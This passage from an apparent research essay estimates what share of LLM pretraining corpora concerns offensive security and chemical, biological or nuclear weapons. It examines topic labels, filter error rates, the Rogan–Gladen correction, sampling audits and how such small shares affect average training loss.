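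Offensive skills account for 14% of the documents but 25% of the tokens, because tutorials and accounts of practice attacks are long. This share depends heavily on what else is in the collection. More than half of the tokens come from command-line manuals, many of which are about everyday computing. Without them, the offensive share of tokens would be 53%. The team also gathered about 700 million tokens of other material, including computing tutorials, internet standards, news and vulnerability notices. Including that material reduces the offensive share to 4% of tokens and less than 1% of documents.

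These proportions reflect what the team chose to collect, so they can't be used as estimates for the web. Applying the 4% and 53% to the flagged share of 0.52% would put offensive text at between 0.02% and 0.28% of FineWeb. A range that wide is of little use, and the true value could still fall outside it.

The hand-collected text behind Primus has a different mix, with descriptions of malware making up less than 1% of its tokens. The 7,301 descriptions total 1.4 million tokens and average 187 each, so most are probably summaries with little room for instructions. The team's experts gathered some of their intelligence from underground forums and from decoy systems that record real attacks, but their purpose was to help defenders recognise threats.

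A better estimate would need people or a language model to rate a random sample of flagged pages for offensive detail. Li and colleagues used this kind of rating for WMDP's computer-security texts, but it covered a code-hosting site, not the web as a whole.

Code is the other large gap in these counts. FineWeb consists of web pages, while people publish many working security tools in code repositories, which developers often add to a training mix separately. *CyberSecurity-100B*, a more recent dataset drawn from another web corpus, Nemotron-CC-v2, at least sorts its web text by whether it contains code, as well as by quality. Despite its name, the dataset has about 4.4 billion English tokens and 46 million Chinese ones. These counts were taken after quality filtering, so they reflect how much good training text was found more than how common the subject is. The data is available only to people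 who apply with an institutional email address and agree to use it for research, education or defence.

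## Chemistry and other weapons subjects: topic labels and developers' own filters

There are no counts for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons comparable to those for biology and security. Neither the large projects that label web pages by topic nor Anthropic's work on filtering gives a figure for how much text concerns any of the three.

Topic labels can still set an upper limit on the share of weapons-relevant text. Expert text on chemical weapons is part of chemistry text, so if chemistry made up 1% of a corpus, the weapons-relevant part could be at most 1%, no matter where one draws the line between harmless and hazardous, though the true share could be far lower.

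### How two projects label the web by topic

Essential AI labeled the documents in *Essential-Web v1.0* by subject, using the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal system. Each extra digit narrows the subject, so science is 5, mathematics is 51 and algebra is 512. Chemistry is 54 and medicine is 61. Each document gets a main label and, if it fits two subjects, a second one. The one-, two- and three-digit levels fill three of the twelve fields attached to every document, and the others include page type, difficulty and faults in the extracted text.

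The company had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, label 104.6 million documents. It then trained a model one sixty-fourth the size to imitate its labels. The smaller model is 50 times faster, which made it practical to label all 23.6 billion documents.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had already used the same approach on a corpus of 200 billion tokens in *Organize the Web*. They labeled each page by topic and by format, such as tutorial or product page. "Science & Technology" is a single topic class, so the labels can't be used to measure chemistry's share separately. *Organize the Web* leaves splitting that class by discipline and allowing more than one topic per page to future work.

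Essential AI's labels could give the share of web text that is about chemistry. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses chemistry as its example of a subject that a researcher could extract with a query that takes under 15 minutes to write. The paper doesn't report the share for chemistry, biology or military science, but it has enough numbers to work out a few others.

| Selection from *Essential-Web v1.0* | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
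|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.52% | not given |
| Computer science and software | 7.61% | not given |
| Scholarly and reference text on medicine | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Selected text on science, engineering, medicine and computing | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The first two rows come from a sample of 102.6 million documents. The mathematics figure is slightly above the "less than 0.5%" that the paper gives elsewhere. The last two rows give the sizes of training sets as shares of the whole corpus. Essential AI made these sets by combining subject labels with quality tests.

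The medical set leaves out news, blogs and product pages, and includes other pages only if both of their subject labels are scientific or medical. Medicine's full share must therefore be higher than 1.8%. A set like this can't give an upper limit on the amount of relevant text, because the pages it leaves out could also contain some.

The missing chemistry figure should be easy to get, because Essential AI has released a one-trillion-token sample already divided by second-level subject. If the sample is random, the size of its chemistry part would give the share directly.

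Computer security shows how loose such a ceiling can be. Computing makes up 7.6% of documents by Essential AI's labels, while the Primus and *RedSage* filters flagged about 0.1% and 0.5% of FineWeb as security text. The ceiling is about 15 to 75 times higher than these counts, and even the counts cover security in general, not just attacks. A chemistry ceiling would probably be looser, because chemical weapons are presumably a smaller part of chemistry than security is of computing.

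### When the labels miss relevant pages

Labelling errors matter more in one direction than in the other. Pages wrongly labelled as chemistry only make the ceiling higher than it needs to be, but relevant pages with some other label can make it too low. If the labels catch a fraction r of the weapons-relevant text, the caught part can't be larger than everything labelled as chemistry, so

true share ≤ labelled share / r

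For mathematics, r looks high. Essential AI picked 42 websites that are almost entirely about mathematics, and its small model gave the right label to 97.6% of their pages. An r of 97.6% would raise a ceiling of 0.52% only to 0.53%.

Pages on specialist websites are easy to label, however. The team also applied its labels to FineMath, a collection that a different classifier selected for mathematical content, and only 61.9% of those documents had mathematics as either label. Many of the rest were labelled physics or economics. FineMath may include pages with little real mathematics, so some of those labels may be right. But if the labels caught only 62% of weapons-relevant chemistry, a labelled share of 1% would mean a ceiling of 1.6%.

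Text about chemical weapons may be even more scattered across subjects. The decimal scheme has separate numbers for chemical engineering and military science. A history of gas warfare would probably go under history, a disarmament treaty under law and a report on poisoned patients under medicine. Most of the proxy knowledge is presumably in chemistry and chemical engineering, so a sensible ceiling would include at least those two. Adding more subjects makes the ceiling less likely to be too low, but less informative.

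You could instead try to tighten the ceiling by counting only one branch of chemistry, but the labels become less reliable as the subjects get narrower. Essential AI measured reliability with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement between two labellers (P_o) for the agreement expected by chance (P_e):

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On 2,017 random pages, the small model scored 0.88 for broad subjects such as science, 0.81 for subjects such as chemistry and 0.63 for their branches. The test was lenient because each labeller could give a page up to two labels, and a single shared label counted as agreement.

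The team also compared the small model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with people. To defend this choice, they had six people each label half of a set of 1,150 documents. Kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and each person agreed more with the two language models in that test than with the other people. These results average subject labels together with harder judgements, such as how much reasoning a page contains, so they don't show how often people disagree about what counts as chemistry.

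The shares also cover only the text left after cleaning. Essential AI removed about 90% of the raw pages before labelling, mainly duplicates and pages in other languages. It exempted likely mathematics and code from some of its quality rules, including one that removes pages where most words contain no letters. Chemistry pages had no such exemption, so cleaning may have removed some tables of chemical data.

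### Papers and books have more chemistry than the web

An upper limit for web pages doesn't apply to a corpus with a lot of scientific literature. In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Essential AI's small model to label a training corpus of about 900 billion tokens from papers and books. The table gives each field's share of tokens.

| Field | Papers | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.87% | 11.05% |
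| Mathematics | 11.81% | 4.44% |
| Biology | 8.91% | 3.36% |
| Physics | 8.79% | 1.86% |
| Computer science | 7.63% | 4.18% |
| Chemistry | 6.55% | 2.84% |
| Engineering | 5.82% | 8.83% |

The books have lower shares for most sciences largely because the humanities and social sciences account for 59% of their tokens.

Qin and colleagues count chemical engineering and military science as engineering, so chemistry's 6.55% is not a safe upper bound for chemical weapons. Adding engineering raises the bound for papers to 12.4%. For nuclear weapons, physics and engineering together give 14.6%. For biological weapons, biology and medicine give 47.8%, which is too high to be useful.

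The chemistry share of the web documents is missing, so comparing it with the share of the papers requires some guesswork. Mathematics makes up about 23 times as large a share of the papers as of the web documents in Essential AI's sample. At that ratio, chemistry would make up about 0.3% of the web. Computing has almost the same share in both, which for chemistry would mean more than 6% of the web. I expect chemistry to be closer to mathematics, because software has far more forums and online manuals than chemistry.

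 The 0.3% is only a rough guess, and it also compares a share of tokens with a share of documents.

For a training mix, the subject's share is a weighted average. If papers make up a fraction w of the tokens, and the subject's share is p in the papers and q in the web text, then

share in the mix = w × p + (1 − w) × q

Chemistry makes up 6.55% of the papers and a guessed 0.3% of the web, so web text with only 5% papers mixed in would be about 0.6% chemistry, twice the web figure. The main experiment by Qin and colleagues was a training stage of 600 billion tokens, half of them scientific, with two tokens from papers for every one from books. If they sampled evenly across fields, the scientific half alone would make chemistry about 2.7% of the stage, or 16 billion tokens. The biology counts showed a similar effect, as the stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues flagged twice as large a share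 of the annealing mix as of the web corpus.

Leaving papers and books out of a corpus doesn't remove a subject from it either. Qin and colleagues trained their starting models on a corpus they describe as excluding all scientific content, but processing cut its web portion by less than 3%, from 4.4 trillion tokens to 4.28 trillion. Essential AI's selection of science and technology text made up 7.3% of its own corpus, even after strict filtering. The two web corpora differ, and some of that 7.3% is about computing, but Qin and colleagues' corpus probably still contained many web pages about science.

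About two-thirds of the paper tokens come from versions that a language model expanded by spelling out the reasoning and explaining technical terms. These versions average about 20,500 tokens each, against 8,200 for papers that a model only cleaned up. Judging by the totals, many papers seem to be in the corpus twice, once in each form. If the model expanded papers in some fields more than others, each field's share of the paper tokens will differ from its share in the original papers.

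A subject's share of web text depends on which sites a crawler visits. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored 3 million pages from about 530,000 sites with ten classifiers, including one for science and one for medicine. Differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between pages on the same site accounted for the rest. A crawl that reached a few more large chemistry sites could therefore have a higher chemistry share even if what people publish hadn't changed.

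### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons text

A developer that wants to remove weapons text needs something more precise than a subject label. Chen and colleagues mention six methods for detecting harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though their list has five entries, two of which come in two versions:

- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a small language model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text.
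- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written rules on what to flag. A second version used rules about a different aspect of the subject.
- **Holdout loss:** a comparison of how well two models predict a document, one of them specialised in harmful text. The team specialised it either by further training or by putting harmful documents in its prompt.
- **fastText:** a very cheap classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
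- **Name matching:** a search for listed names that call for extra caution, scored by how densely they occur in the document.

Holdout loss uses the same measure as training. Suppose an ordinary model has an average loss of 2.5 nats on a document and the specialised model has 2.0. The specialised model gives each correct token a probability about 1.6 times as high on average, which suggests that the document resembles the harmful text that model was trained on. Both models might predict a cake recipe well, so the difference in loss would be close to zero and the filter would let it through.

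Name matching scores documents by the density of matched names, so it doesn't favour long documents as the biology blocklist did. But it could miss a short harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless document.

Chen and colleagues compared all the methods except name matching by their F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

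F1 reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and a low value for either lowers it. The prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. A score of 0.94 could mean 94% for both precision and recall, or perfect recall with 89% precision, so F1 alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier makes.

It also doesn't show how many of the flags would be correct on the web, where harmful text is rare. But the false-positive rate was probably lower on the web than in the test, because the harmless test documents were answers to chemistry and biology exam questions, which are harder to distinguish from weapons text than most web pages.

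The test also left out two of the four kinds of weapon, radiological and nuclear, because its harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions and WMDP has no section on either. The two F1 scores therefore do not directly measure how well the classifiers detect text on those subjects.

The team ran the fine-tuned classifier on the whole corpus because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive. The prompted classifier had the best F1 score, but when the team added it as a second stage, the combination failed to reduce the model's harmful knowledge in the training experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test, or that written rules may define harm less well than labelled examples do. Either explanation is a reason not to treat high F1 scores on synthetic text as a measure of accuracy on a real corpus.

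### What developers disclose about amounts

The rest of Anthropic's post doesn't give enough information to work out how much text the filter removed. The team took extra documents from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered training sets had the same number of examples, so comparing their sizes doesn't show how much was removed. A published share would also combine all four kinds of weapon, so readers would still need a separate figure for chemistry.

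*Essential-Web v1.0* says that even open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, rarely come with details of their training data, and that developers are disclosing less as datasets grow. It calls training data "arguably the most valuable, yet least shared, asset" behind modern language models, which suggests a commercial motive for keeping it private.

Qin and colleagues are an exception, since they list the sources and token counts behind their starting models. *Organize the Web* argues that better documentation of this kind would help policymakers as well as developers. A developer could publish the share of text its weapons filter removed, the filter's threshold and an estimate of its precision, without releasing the documents or the list of names it searched for.

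## From flagged documents to a true share of tokens

Even if every developer published its flagged share, the figure would need two corrections before anyone could relate it to a model's loss. The share includes false alarms and leaves out missed documents. It also usually counts documents, while loss is averaged over tokens.

### The correction formula

Suppose a fraction p of a corpus is hazardous text under some stated definition. A filter flags part of that fraction, in proportion to its recall, and part of the remaining 1 − p, in proportion to its false-positive rate. Together these make up the flagged share:

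flagged share = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

For the invented set of 1,000 documents used earlier, this is 90% × 2% + 5% × 98%, or 6.7%. Solving the equation for p gives

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the same example, this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%, which is correct. The subtraction removes the flags that the filter would raise even in a corpus with no hazardous text, and the division corrects for the hazardous documents it missed.

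Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to cases where one language model marks another's answers as right or wrong.

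The formula is undefined if a filter flags hazardous and harmless documents at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, the flagged share does not depend on p.

### Rare categories

Suppose 0.1% of a corpus is hazardous and a filter has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter correctly flags 0.098% of the corpus and wrongly flags 0.999%. The flagged share is therefore about 1.1%, eleven times the true share, and about one flag in eleven is correct.

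With exact inputs, the formula recovers the true share of 0.1% from the 1.1%. But researchers have to measure the false-positive rate, and a small error there has a large effect. If they measured 0.9% instead of 1%, they would calculate a hazardous share of 0.2%. If they measured 1.1%, the result would be slightly below zero. Errors in recall have much less effect, since entering 88% instead of 98% would only raise the result from 0.10% to 0.11%.

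Measuring the false-positive rate accurately takes many labels. To estimate p in this example with a standard error of 20%, researchers would need to label about 260,000 harmless documents typical of the corpus. They would need only about 25,000 labels if they instead read random documents, without using the filter, and counted the hazardous ones. The formula requires more labels because false alarms are ten times as common as hazardous documents, so chance variation in their number causes a large error in p.

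Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J before trusting a corrected figure. J is the denominator of the correction formula, recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples the variance.

A low J is a good reason to distrust a corrected share, but when the category is rare, the share can be unreliable even if J is high. The filter in the example has a nearly perfect J of 0.97, yet an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimate of its false-positive rate can still double the corrected share or reduce it to zero.

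### A negative share for the biology blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues published enough test results to try the formula on their blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms. The larger of their two tests had 10,809 documents with proxy knowledge and 19,521 without. The blocklist's recall was 98.21%, so it caught about 10,616 of the proxy documents. Its precision was 44.02%, so it flagged about 24,115 documents in all. About 13,500 of those were false alarms, which gives a false-positive rate of about 69%.

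In the pretraining corpus the blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents, so the formula gives

p = (8.42% − 69.16%) / (98.21% − 69.16%) ≈ −209%

A negative share is impossible. The smaller test, which had no web pages, also implies one, with a false-positive rate of 53% and a hazardous share of about −100%.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are inconsistent. As Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test* explains for medical tests, the correction works only when the share of positive results lies between the false-positive rate and the recall. The blocklist's 8.42% is far below that range. The usual interpretation of a result below zero, given in the notes to Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, is that the assumed error rates don't fit the survey.

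The blocklist wrongly flagged 69% of harmless documents in the test, but that rate can't apply to the whole corpus. If the blocklist catches 98% of proxy documents, an overall flagged share of 8.42% means that it wrongly flags at most about 8.4% of the others. The rate was much higher in the test because about a third of the harmless documents there were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, and many of the rest were biology papers. Most of the corpus is unlike these documents. A page of holiday reviews, for example, is unlikely to contain two specialist virology terms.

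A filter's false-positive rate therefore depends on the harmless text it was tested on. Fiedler found the same dependence when language models graded answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison of two models, using the same error rates for both made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval showed no sign of the error.

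The blocklist's result is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch would be harder to notice. If the test documents had implied a false-positive rate of 8%, the formula would have given a hazardous share of 0.47%, which would have looked reasonable even if it were wrong.

### Reading a random sample of the corpus

Researchers can avoid carrying error rates over from a test set if they label documents from the corpus itself. In the simplest version, they draw documents at random, read them and count the ones that fit the definition. The standard error of the result, as a fraction of the share they are estimating, is

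relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

where n is the number of documents they read. For a rare category this is close to one divided by the square root of the number of hits. A relative standard error of 20% therefore takes about 25 hits, however rare the category is, and the rarer it is the more documents people have to read to find 25.

| True share | Documents for a 20% relative standard error | Reading time at one minute each |
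|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,500 | 41 hours |
| 0.1% | about 25,000 | 420 hours |
| 0.01% | about 250,000 | 4,200 hours |

The sample in the last row would take one person about two years of full-time work and still give only a rough estimate. If the true share were 0.01%, about 95% of such samples would give estimates between 0.006% and 0.014%. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, which the published filters can't do.

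A filter can reduce the reading if researchers treat it as a way of sorting the corpus. They draw one random sample from the flagged documents and another from the unflagged ones, and combine the results:

p = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

The miss rate here is the fraction of unflagged documents that belong to the category. The equation doesn't use the filter's recall or false-positive rate. A poor filter makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because every number comes from the corpus being measured.

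Both samples should be drawn at random from the whole corpus. Sampling a few files or a single crawl is easier but gives a less reliable estimate for the same number of pages, because pages from the same site resemble each other and the share of text that RedSage flagged as security-related varied from crawl to crawl.

### Sampling by score band

Because classifiers produce scores, researchers can divide the corpus into score bands instead of only flagged and unflagged documents. To get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of documents, they should read a number from each band proportional to the band's share of the corpus times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of the band that is hazardous. They can estimate q roughly from a small pilot sample.

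In the following invented corpus, 0.01% of all documents are hazardous.

| Score band | Share of corpus | Hazardous fraction of band | Contribution to p | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% | 100 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 1,400 |
| Low | 98.99% | close to zero | close to zero | see below |

Reading 1,500 documents from the high and middle bands gives a relative standard error of about 20%, the same as reading 250,000 documents drawn at random from the corpus. Treating the two bands as one flagged group would require reading about 2,500 for the same error. Most of the reduction in reading therefore comes from the filter, and separating the bands reduces it a little further.

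The catch is the low band. Suppose the researchers read 1,500 documents from it and find nothing. If a fraction q of the band were hazardous, the chance of finding nothing in n documents would be (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so a sample with no hits gives an upper limit of

q ≤ 3/n, with 95% confidence

For 1,500 documents, the limit is 0.2%. The low band covers nearly the whole corpus, so it could still contain twenty times as much hazardous text as the other two bands together. The researchers would have to read about 150,000 documents and find nothing hazardous to lower the limit to 0.002% of the corpus, a fifth of what the other two bands contain.

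So a filter makes it easy to measure what it catches, but proving that it misses little takes almost as much work as measuring without a filter. Small samples from each band are even weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues drew 50 pages per band when they chose the threshold for Primus, and a band with no security pages among those 50 could still be up to 6% security text.

If the hazardous fraction drops from 50% to 0.5% and then to one in several thousand in successively lower score bands, it is probably lower still in the lowest band. This evidence is indirect, though. A classifier gives its lowest scores to text unlike anything in its training examples, so hazardous text in an unusual form or another language could end up there too.

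### What an audit of the biology filter would take

O'Brien and colleagues have already done half of such an audit. Llama 3.3 70B labelled nearly 75,000 flagged web pages and judged that 11.4% contained proxy knowledge. If those pages were a random sample of all flagged documents, then flagged documents with proxy knowledge make up 8.42% × 11.4%, or about 0.96%, of the corpus. With a sample this large, the sampling error in this figure would rarely exceed 0.02 percentage points.

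The other half is missing because Llama labelled no pages that the blocklist had passed. A small sample would have been enough. If Llama had labelled 5,500 random unflagged pages, 7% of the number of flagged pages it labelled, and found no proxy knowledge, the unflagged part of the corpus could contribute at most about 0.05 percentage points. This requires far fewer labels than in the invented corpus because biology proxy knowledge is less rare, at around 1% of documents.

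Finding more hits would be just as useful. If 55 of the 5,500 pages had contained proxy knowledge, the unflagged documents would contribute another 0.92 percentage points, and the total would be almost 1.9%. The blocklist's recall on the web would then be only about 51%, compared with 98% in the tests.

### When a language model does the labelling

Few teams can pay experts to read 250,000 documents, but a language model can label that many quickly. Essential AI used one to label more than 100 million documents. The model also raises false alarms, though, and when a category is rare, these can still outnumber the documents it flags correctly.

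Suppose that 0.01% of documents are hazardous and that a language model wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. A random sample of 250,000 documents would contain about 25 hazardous ones, and the model would wrongly flag about 250 harmless ones. Counting every flagged document as hazardous would give a share of about 0.11%, eleven times the true share. The model's labels could be trusted without checks only if its false-positive rate were well below the hazardous share.

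One remedy is to have people also label a small random part of the sample, then correct the model's estimate by the average difference between their labels and the model's. This method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

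For a very rare category, though, the method can be worse than not using the model at all. Suppose the model in the example catches 90% of hazardous documents. By Chen, Lu and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about 2.5 million documents to reach a relative standard error of 20%, against 250,000 if they ignored the model's labels, again because the model's mistakes are ten times as common as hazardous documents. A tuned version gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. It can't do worse than people alone, but here it would reduce the 250,000 labels needed by only about 7%.

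Both versions assume that people label a random part of the sample, regardless of what the model said about each document. Having people check the documents that the model labelled hazardous is far more efficient. In the example, one person could read all of these, about 270, in a day. This would remove the false alarms, so the only remaining error would come from the two or three hazardous documents that the model missed. A mistake about the model's recall would then change the estimate only in proportion. If researchers believed the recall was 90% and it was really 80%, their estimate would be about a tenth too low.

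How often language models make such mistakes depends on the task. Fiedler measured J values in biology that ranged from 0.09 to 0.53 for two different graders, while those in mathematics ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. Deciding whether an exam answer is right is probably harder than deciding what a web page is about, so labels for proxy knowledge may be more accurate than these grades. But Llama had to separate proxy knowledge from ordinary biology, which is a much finer distinction than one between general subjects.

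The 11.4% precision estimate is quite sensitive to Llama's labelling errors. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for these errors within the flagged group, where proxy documents are less rare. If Llama caught 90% of the proxy documents there and wrongly labelled 5% of the others as proxy documents, the blocklist's true precision would be 7.5%, and flagged proxy documents would make up 0.63% of the corpus, not 0.96%. If it wrongly labelled 10% of the others at the same catch rate, that share would fall to 0.15%.

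Experts could settle this by reading about 1,000 pages, half from those Llama labelled as proxy knowledge and half from the rest. If about half of Llama's positive labels and 99% of its negative ones were right, the flagged documents would contribute 0.56% of the corpus, with a margin of error of about 0.08 percentage points. The experts would first have to agree on the definition, since a disagreement about where ordinary virology ends could easily change the estimate by more than the sampling error.

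### Converting documents to tokens

A share of documents becomes a share of tokens after two adjustments:

share of tokens = share of documents × length ratio × on-topic fraction

The length ratio is the average length of a document in the category divided by the average length of all documents. The on-topic fraction is the share of tokens in the category's documents that are about the subject. It excludes, for example, the long section on funding and two pages of acknowledgments that a thesis on vaccine design may contain.

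The length ratio can be calculated from any paper that reports both documents and tokens. It was about 1.0 for web pages flagged by the RedSage filter, 1.7 for Essential AI's selection of science and technology text and 1.8 for its medical text. Serious technical writing seems to be longer than the average web page, although Essential AI's quality tests may also have favoured long pages.

In a corpus with several kinds of text, the ratio also depends on which kinds the flagged documents come from. The annealing mix of O'Brien and colleagues shows how much these kinds can differ.

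| Source in the annealing mix | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (DCLM) | 23% | 50% | 1,220 |
| Scientific papers | 35% | 23% | 370 |
| Instruction-following exercises | 32% | 17% | 290 |
| Wikipedia | 7% | 7% | 600 |
| Stack Exchange | 3% | 3% | 570 |

The blocklist followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 flagged 4.96% of these documents. The flagged documents would contain 3.3% of the tokens if they were all scientific papers of average length, and 10.8% if they were all web pages of average length. The team didn't publish the number of flagged tokens.

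Using the average length of flagged documents would be a mistake if the filter is more likely to flag long ones, as the blocklist probably is. Researchers can avoid this problem in an audit by recording the length of each document that people have confirmed.

### How much of a flagged document is on topic

Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence on the on-topic fraction because they labelled individual tokens as well as documents. They studied medical content in FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational value.

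They needed more token labels than people could produce by hand, so they started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable idea. About 600 of these features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it very strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count, not just its last word.

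This labelling method was too slow for a whole corpus, so the researchers trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. The classifier used the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" could refer to medicine or to computer security. A separate classifier labelled whole documents.

| Measurement on FineWeb-Edu | Result |
|---|---|
| Documents that the document classifier flagged as medical | 18% |
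| Medical tokens within those documents | about 50% |
| Documents with no medical tokens | about 23% |
| Documents with more than 10% medical tokens | 37% |

Half of the text in the flagged documents was therefore not about medicine. If flagged documents were of average length, they would make up 18% of the corpus's tokens, but the medical text in them would make up only 9%. A developer who removed these documents would discard as much unrelated text as medical text.

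At least 19% of all documents had more than 10% medical tokens but were not flagged by the classifier. If all documents were the same length, these would add at least 1.9% of the corpus's tokens, bringing the medical total to about 11% or more. At least a sixth of the medical tokens would then be in unflagged documents. The 18% overestimates medicine's share of tokens unless the unflagged documents contain much more medical text than this minimum.

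The figure of 23% for documents with no medical tokens is the least reliable of the four. It comes from the small classifier, which disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens, and a single token wrongly labelled as medical is enough to remove a document from the group. If the classifier made this error on one token in 1,000, independently for each token, a 1,000-token document with no medical text would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the effect smaller, but the true figure could be well above 23%. The 37% is more reliable, because a document needs many medical tokens to pass the 10% mark.

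### What carries over to weapons-relevant text

These percentages can't be applied to biology proxy knowledge or computer attacks. Medicine is a huge subject, and Rathi and Radford defined it to include symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, immunology and virology. They also chose an educational corpus because models trained on ordinary FineWeb did badly on medical questions in early experiments. General web pages would have a lower medical share, and the share for any weapons-relevant category would be far lower.

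The pattern should carry over, though. Much of the text in documents about a subject is about something else, and some text on the subject appears in documents about other things. For example, Rathi and Radford print a sample about hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella in passing, when it says that sterile growing conditions reduce the risk of food poisoning.

For a rare subject, such scattered text could be a larger part of the total, because the unflagged documents are nearly the whole corpus. Suppose that all documents are the same length, 0.1% of them are about a subject, and half of the tokens in those documents are on topic. They contribute 0.05% of all tokens. If 1% of the other documents are 2% on topic, they add another 0.02%. Counting only the documents about the subject would then miss more than a quarter of the on-topic tokens.

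It is less clear whether the scattered tokens matter. A passing mention of salmonella teaches a model very little about bacteria. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, which are not always the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Advanced laboratory knowledge probably takes whole paragraphs to explain, so stray tokens may raise the count without teaching a model much.

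Flagged documents that Llama labelled as containing biology proxy knowledge make up 0.96% of the documents in the pretraining corpus. If the length ratio is between 1.0 and 1.8 and half of the text is on topic, they would contribute about 0.5% to 0.9% of tokens. The token share would be close to the document share because the documents' extra length and unrelated text partly cancel out. The estimate excludes unflagged documents, and it would fall by a third if Llama wrongly gave this label to 5% of the flagged pages that lack such knowledge.

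Researchers could skip the conversion by sampling tokens directly. They would pick random positions in the corpus, read the paragraph around each one and decide whether it is about the subject. Long documents would automatically get more weight, and unrelated sections within a document would not be counted as relevant. The sample sizes are the same as for documents, so estimating a share of 0.01% would still take about 250,000 positions. But a paragraph takes much less time to read than a whole page.

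## How far a small share can move average loss

With a subject's share in tokens, a short calculation gives its effect on a model's average loss. If a fraction f of a corpus's N tokens is hazardous text, the average splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − f) × loss on other text + f × loss on hazardous text

This is exact, however one draws the line between the two kinds of text. Suppose that 0.1% of the tokens are hazardous and that a model's loss is 3 nats on those and 2 nats on everything else. Its average loss is 2.001. If it then learns the hazardous subject well enough to bring that loss down from 3 to 2, and nothing else changes, the average falls to 2.000. In general, when only the hazardous part improves, by d nats,

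fall in average loss = f × d

An improvement of 1 nat means the model gives the correct tokens about 2.7 times the probability it did before, on geometric average. An improvement of 0.1 nats raises that probability by about 11%.

| Share of tokens (f) | Fall if d = 0.1 nats | Fall if d = 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 8.42% | 0.0084 | 0.084 |
| 0.94% | 0.00094 | 0.0094 |
| 0.10% | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

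The first two rows use the shares of documents that O'Brien and colleagues' biology filters flagged, as if they were shares of tokens. The third is Primus's token share for computer security, and the fourth is an illustration for a narrower category. The top row is an extreme case because most of the blocklist's flags were probably wrong, so a model that improved by 1 nat on all of that text would have learned much besides virology.

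Loss can't go below zero, which also limits how much better prediction of hazardous tokens can lower the average. If those tokens make up 0.1% of the text and have an average loss of 3 nats, predicting them all perfectly would lower the overall average by only 0.003 nats.

This calculation assumes that loss on all other text stays the same, but learning virology presumably also helps a model a little with hospital websites and news about vaccines. At f = 0.1%, an improvement of 0.001 nats on all other text moves the average about as much as an improvement of 1 nat on the hazardous text. A measured change in the average therefore doesn't show which text it came from.

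### Compared with the luck of the seed

A random seed fixes the random numbers used in training. Two runs that differ only in their seeds start from different parameters and usually process the text in a different order, so they end with slightly different losses. A change in loss smaller than this variation is hard to notice by comparing two models.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. Almost all of this came from the seeds, since the limited test text accounted for only about 0.0006. With higher learning rates or smaller batches, the variation between seeds was up to three times as large.

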